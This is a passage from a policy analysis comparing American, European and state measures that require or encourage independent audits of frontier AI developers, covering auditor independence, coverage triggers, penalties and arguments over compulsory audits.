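| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Bill in Congress | Above 10²⁶ operations, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Every year, compliance with the company's own framework |
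| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Bill in Congress | The same, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | At least every six months, whether the safeguards are adequate |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The six companies that signed | Whether internal controls work, at no set interval |

| Measure | Independence of the auditor | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty |
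|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Independent evaluators whom the company chooses, or experts whom the Commission appoints | The Commission, with a public summary in some cases | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | No auditor | The public sees the company's own reports | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Free of the company's control; pay can't depend on the result | No rule for audit results; the state sees the auditor's methods | Loss of recognition |
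| California AB 1405 | No relationship likely to impair objectivity | The audited company | Removal from the register and referral to prosecutors |
| New York RAISE Act | No auditor | The public sees the company's own reports | $1 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | No financial interest either way; pay can't depend on the result | The public and the state, both with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
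| FRONTIER Act, large | As Illinois | The public with redactions; the Commerce Department apparently in full | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Government licence, which requires independence from the AI industry | The Commerce Department in full; the public with redactions | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| White House accord | Undefined | A committee of the company's board | None |

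### Outside testing in Europe

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", roughly a risk of harm on a very large scale. It presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission, which enforces this part of the act, can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities or reach. Developers must evaluate the designated or presumed models and reduce the risks, but they may do the evaluation themselves.

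Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted in 2025, must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. A company can skip this testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The first exemption makes sense for minor updates, but the developer judges whether it applies. A company that uses the second must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it hasn't promised these outside tests, though it has the same legal duties as its rivals.

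The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It may do so to assess compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. It can demand access to the model, including the source code, and fine a developer that refuses. Here the developer neither chooses nor pays the evaluator. But the Commission has to decide to act, so a developer whose reports raise no suspicion may never face an evaluation.

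The European rules tie outside testing to the public stakes more closely than any other measure in force, because they require new outside tests for a more capable model but not for a harmless variant. However, the code requires evaluation rather than an audit, so no outsider has to determine whether the company followed its own release procedure.

### California and New York: reports without audits

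The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and disclose the extent to which outsiders helped assess each new model. A developer that used no outsiders can meet the disclosure requirement by saying so. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, California's expert group had recommended third-party audits because "transparency and independent risk assessment are essential".

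New York came closer to requiring an outside audit. The original RAISE Act would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted report and, according to Mondaq, send it to the state's homeland security division. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment removed the audit to align the act with California's law. The amendment also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

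California enacted two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organisations", a version of the licensed verifiers that Fathom proposed. The law does not require developers to hire one. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards for AI. The final law does not create that commission.

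A developer still has a modest reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues it over harm from its model, an audit that followed the recognised standards is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. This benefit is much weaker than the partial protection from lawsuits in Fathom's proposal, so a certificate granted too easily would do less damage. SB 813 establishes only a way to recognise the assessors, although the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes it as a voluntary framework that establishes independent assessments.

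AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, bans unregistered people from selling the audits it covers, and lets the public report misconduct. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version extended this ban for 12 months after the audit. The final version is weaker, because an auditor who hopes to be hired soon after the audit has much the same reason to be lenient as one who is negotiating for a job during it.

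Neither law requires an audit, so neither matches auditing to the stakes. If California later requires audits, the two laws could still help by preparing a supply of auditors whom the state can investigate and remove.

### Illinois: an annual audit from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, is the first American law to require an outside audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit the act's most significant difference from the laws in California and New York. A developer that qualifies after the start of 2028 has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

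The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real power. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as danger thresholds and the theft of models, but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. The auditor therefore checks the company largely against its own promises, so a developer with vague promises will find it easier to pass.

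The company also chooses and pays the auditor. The act bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars any payment that depends on the audit's result. It doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether Anthropic could hire Accenture, its partner in a joint business. Even an auditor with no such interest wants the company to hire it again next year, as auditors did under Gujarat's old system.

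The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary", but the act doesn't mention interviews with staff. The company has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send it to the state. Officials can request access, but only to a redacted report. Another clause protects any unredacted copy the state holds from public disclosure, so legislators apparently expected that officials might obtain one, though the act gives them no clear way to do so.

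Illinois requires an audit only of large developers, and it requires the same yearly audit of each. Neither a serious incident nor a new model that could help build a weapon brings the audit forward. Major releases come roughly 110 days apart, so a developer could release three between audits. The audit should catch broken promises and missing records, but it is only loosely proportional to the stakes.

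### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go much further. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in committee, and it does not appear to have become law since. If this Congress does not pass it before ending in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

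Large developers would undergo a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois, except that auditors would have an explicit right to question staff and examine systems. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months, and would decide whether to report more often based on "the nature, severity, and evolution of the catastrophic risks". It would also examine models that the developer uses only internally.

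Several other provisions address weaknesses that appeared in earlier cases.

- The verifier sends its report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company can't edit it first.
- If new information invalidates a finding, the verifier has seven days to report the change.
- Officials can order another assessment after an incident, or to check whether someone else can reproduce a finding. This resembles the second team in Gujarat, though nothing requires officials to order repeats regularly.
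- A verifier that discovers an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can restrict or suspend the model.

This bill comes closest of the measures to auditing in proportion to the stakes, because audit frequency depends on a judgment about danger by someone other than the developer. Its test for adequate safeguards is less convincing. A verifier must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model brings benefits worth $10 billion a year, it passes if the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster is below 1%. Nobody can currently measure such a chance well enough to distinguish 0.1% from 2%. The test also allows more danger from more valuable models. One with benefits worth $100 billion a year would pass with a yearly chance of almost 10%.

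The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a disaster. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence, so a careless verifier could lose its licence but wouldn't have to pay damages. This may attract more firms to a small market, but it would also remove one reason for them to be thorough.

The federal law would mostly preempt state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws affected. Illinois's act already lets developers comply through a designated federal law if that law requires audits at least as strict as the state's.

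### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord that describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems.

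The National Law Review points out that the accord doesn't specify who counts as independent, what the auditor must test or whether anyone must publish the result. It carries no penalty and doesn't provide for more auditing as the danger grows. OpenAI could therefore present its four limited assessments as fulfilling it. The accord does commit competing companies to the principle of an outside check, and it includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. That could make it harder for them to oppose a legal duty to be audited in principle.

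### What the triggers miss

Most of these measures use easily measured figures, such as revenue and computing power, to decide which companies to cover. Laws can also use the number of users. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audit with those under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. All these figures are proxies for danger, so a threshold based on any of them can cover companies that pose little danger and miss others that pose a lot.

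| Trigger | Dangerous case it would miss | Harmless case it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | A well-funded start-up whose model can help design a virus but has no customers yet | A telephone company with a large but mediocre general-purpose model |
| Computing power | A capable model that learned cheaply from a larger model's answers | A wastefully trained model that is weaker than ones anyone can download |
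| AI spending | A small team that removes the safeguards from a powerful free model | A company that spent billions on models that failed |
| Number of users | A powerful model that only the developer's own staff and agents use | A popular homework helper with weak abilities |

Requiring a company to meet two triggers reduces needless audits but also misses more of the dangerous cases. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that spent $4 billion on AI over three years but earned only $40 million would escape every audit, because only companies that exceed both limits are audited. A specialised model for designing proteins would also be exempt, whatever its cost, since the American measures cover only general-purpose models.

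Companies that build on other people's models usually aren't covered either. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a company that only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer in New York. It could give a model hacking tools and internet access without taking on any of the act's duties.

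A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

The FRONTIER Act requires officials to review its thresholds at least every two years, taking account of more efficient training methods. But they may only raise the thresholds, so covering dangerous models trained with less computing power would take a new act of Congress. The EU's approach is safer, because the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the numerical limit.

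### Would the penalties deter a false report?

The next table applies the deterrence condition to a false report worth $1 billion to a developer, assuming that a developer who is caught loses the gain and pays the maximum fine.

| Penalty | Fine | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, one first violation | $1 million | 0.999 |
| FRONTIER Act, false report online for 30 days | $30 million | 0.97 |
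| FRONTIER Act, false report online for a year | $365 million | 0.73 |
| EU, developer with a turnover of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 0.40 |

The Illinois figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A court might count several false statements as separate violations, but the fines would reach $1 billion only with 334 violations. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine does better because it grows while the lie remains undiscovered, provided that courts treat each day the statement stays online as a new violation.

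If audits catch half of the false reports, only the European fine in this example is large enough to deter the lie, and only if the company is large enough. For a developer with a turnover of $1 billion, the fine would be about $30 million, and the probability of being caught would have to be 0.97. If developers keep what they gained even when caught, the required probability for the larger company rises from 0.40 to 0.67, and no amount of auditing would make the $1 million fine sufficient. In Illinois, audits will have to deter lies mainly by damaging a company's reputation or exposing it to lawsuits.

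The laws also differ on complacency. Illinois excuses a false statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that never looked for problems could still be liable. The FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements in transparency reports covers only statements the company knows are false, so a complacent company would not violate it.

### Arguments over compulsory audits

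The main argument for requiring audits by law is that voluntary ones fail when the public most needs them, because a developer with something to hide can refuse access, narrow the questions or end the arrangement. A legal requirement also means that careful developers no longer pay for audits that their rivals avoid. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which campaigns to slow AI development, told CBS News (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*) that companies probably won't take strong enough measures "without the government stepping in".

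Cost is a weak objection to audits for the companies these measures cover. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more. One million dollars is about 0.2% of revenue for a company that just meets the Illinois threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Staff time and delay may be a bigger burden than the fee, but the Illinois audit doesn't delay any release.

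Governments also bear costs. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5–10 million a year to run an early version of the auditor register. If the register led to only ten audits a year, it would cost the state $500,000 to $1 million per audit. The register also covers audits of other AI systems, so the real cost per audit could be much lower.

Critics also worry that audits will protect established companies from new competitors. The usual response is to exempt small companies. A June draft of federal legislation covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The FRONTIER Act instead determines coverage mainly by AI spending. Scott Franklin, one of the Act's sponsors, argues in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that this spares start-ups and smaller innovators.

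It does, but it also exempts start-ups with dangerous models. Small companies could instead have a lighter audit that starts with an outside test of what the model can do. This would cost them less than a full audit and still cover start-ups with dangerous models, and a levy on the largest developers could pay for it. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's audits, though not the whole bill, but that is weak evidence that audits wouldn't hurt competition, because OpenAI can afford them more easily than a new rival can.

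The objection that standards are premature is stronger. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", but evaluators say no such standards exist for their work on frontier AI. A law could make weak methods permanent, or encourage auditors to check requirements that have little to do with danger. Virginia has chosen to study the idea first, and a new law there directs officials to assess whether licensed verifiers would be feasible (DLA Piper, 2026).

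The strength of the objection depends on what the auditor has to conclude. The Illinois audit mostly checks whether a company kept its promises, so immature science is a poor reason to delay it. Immature science is a much better reason to doubt that a verifier can tell whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by requiring officials to revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods have become obsolete. Waiting for agreement on standards would also slow their development, because auditors develop standards partly by doing audits and comparing the results.

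Companies reasonably fear losing secrets, since each outsider with access to a model or its training methods is another person a thief could bribe or hack. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on site, take no notes and remove no documents. These restrictions protect secrets, but without notes an auditor will struggle to explain a disputed finding, and a second team will struggle to repeat the work.

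The FRONTIER Act would limit security rules for licensed verifiers to those "narrowly tailored" to protect secrets, and would require the report to describe any restriction that mattered. Developers and verifiers would have to keep the full report and supporting evidence for at least five years and show them to officials on request. Officials could challenge excessive redactions. Leaving most of the evidence with the developer until officials ask for it is safer than collecting every company's secrets in one government office, where a single break-in could expose them all.
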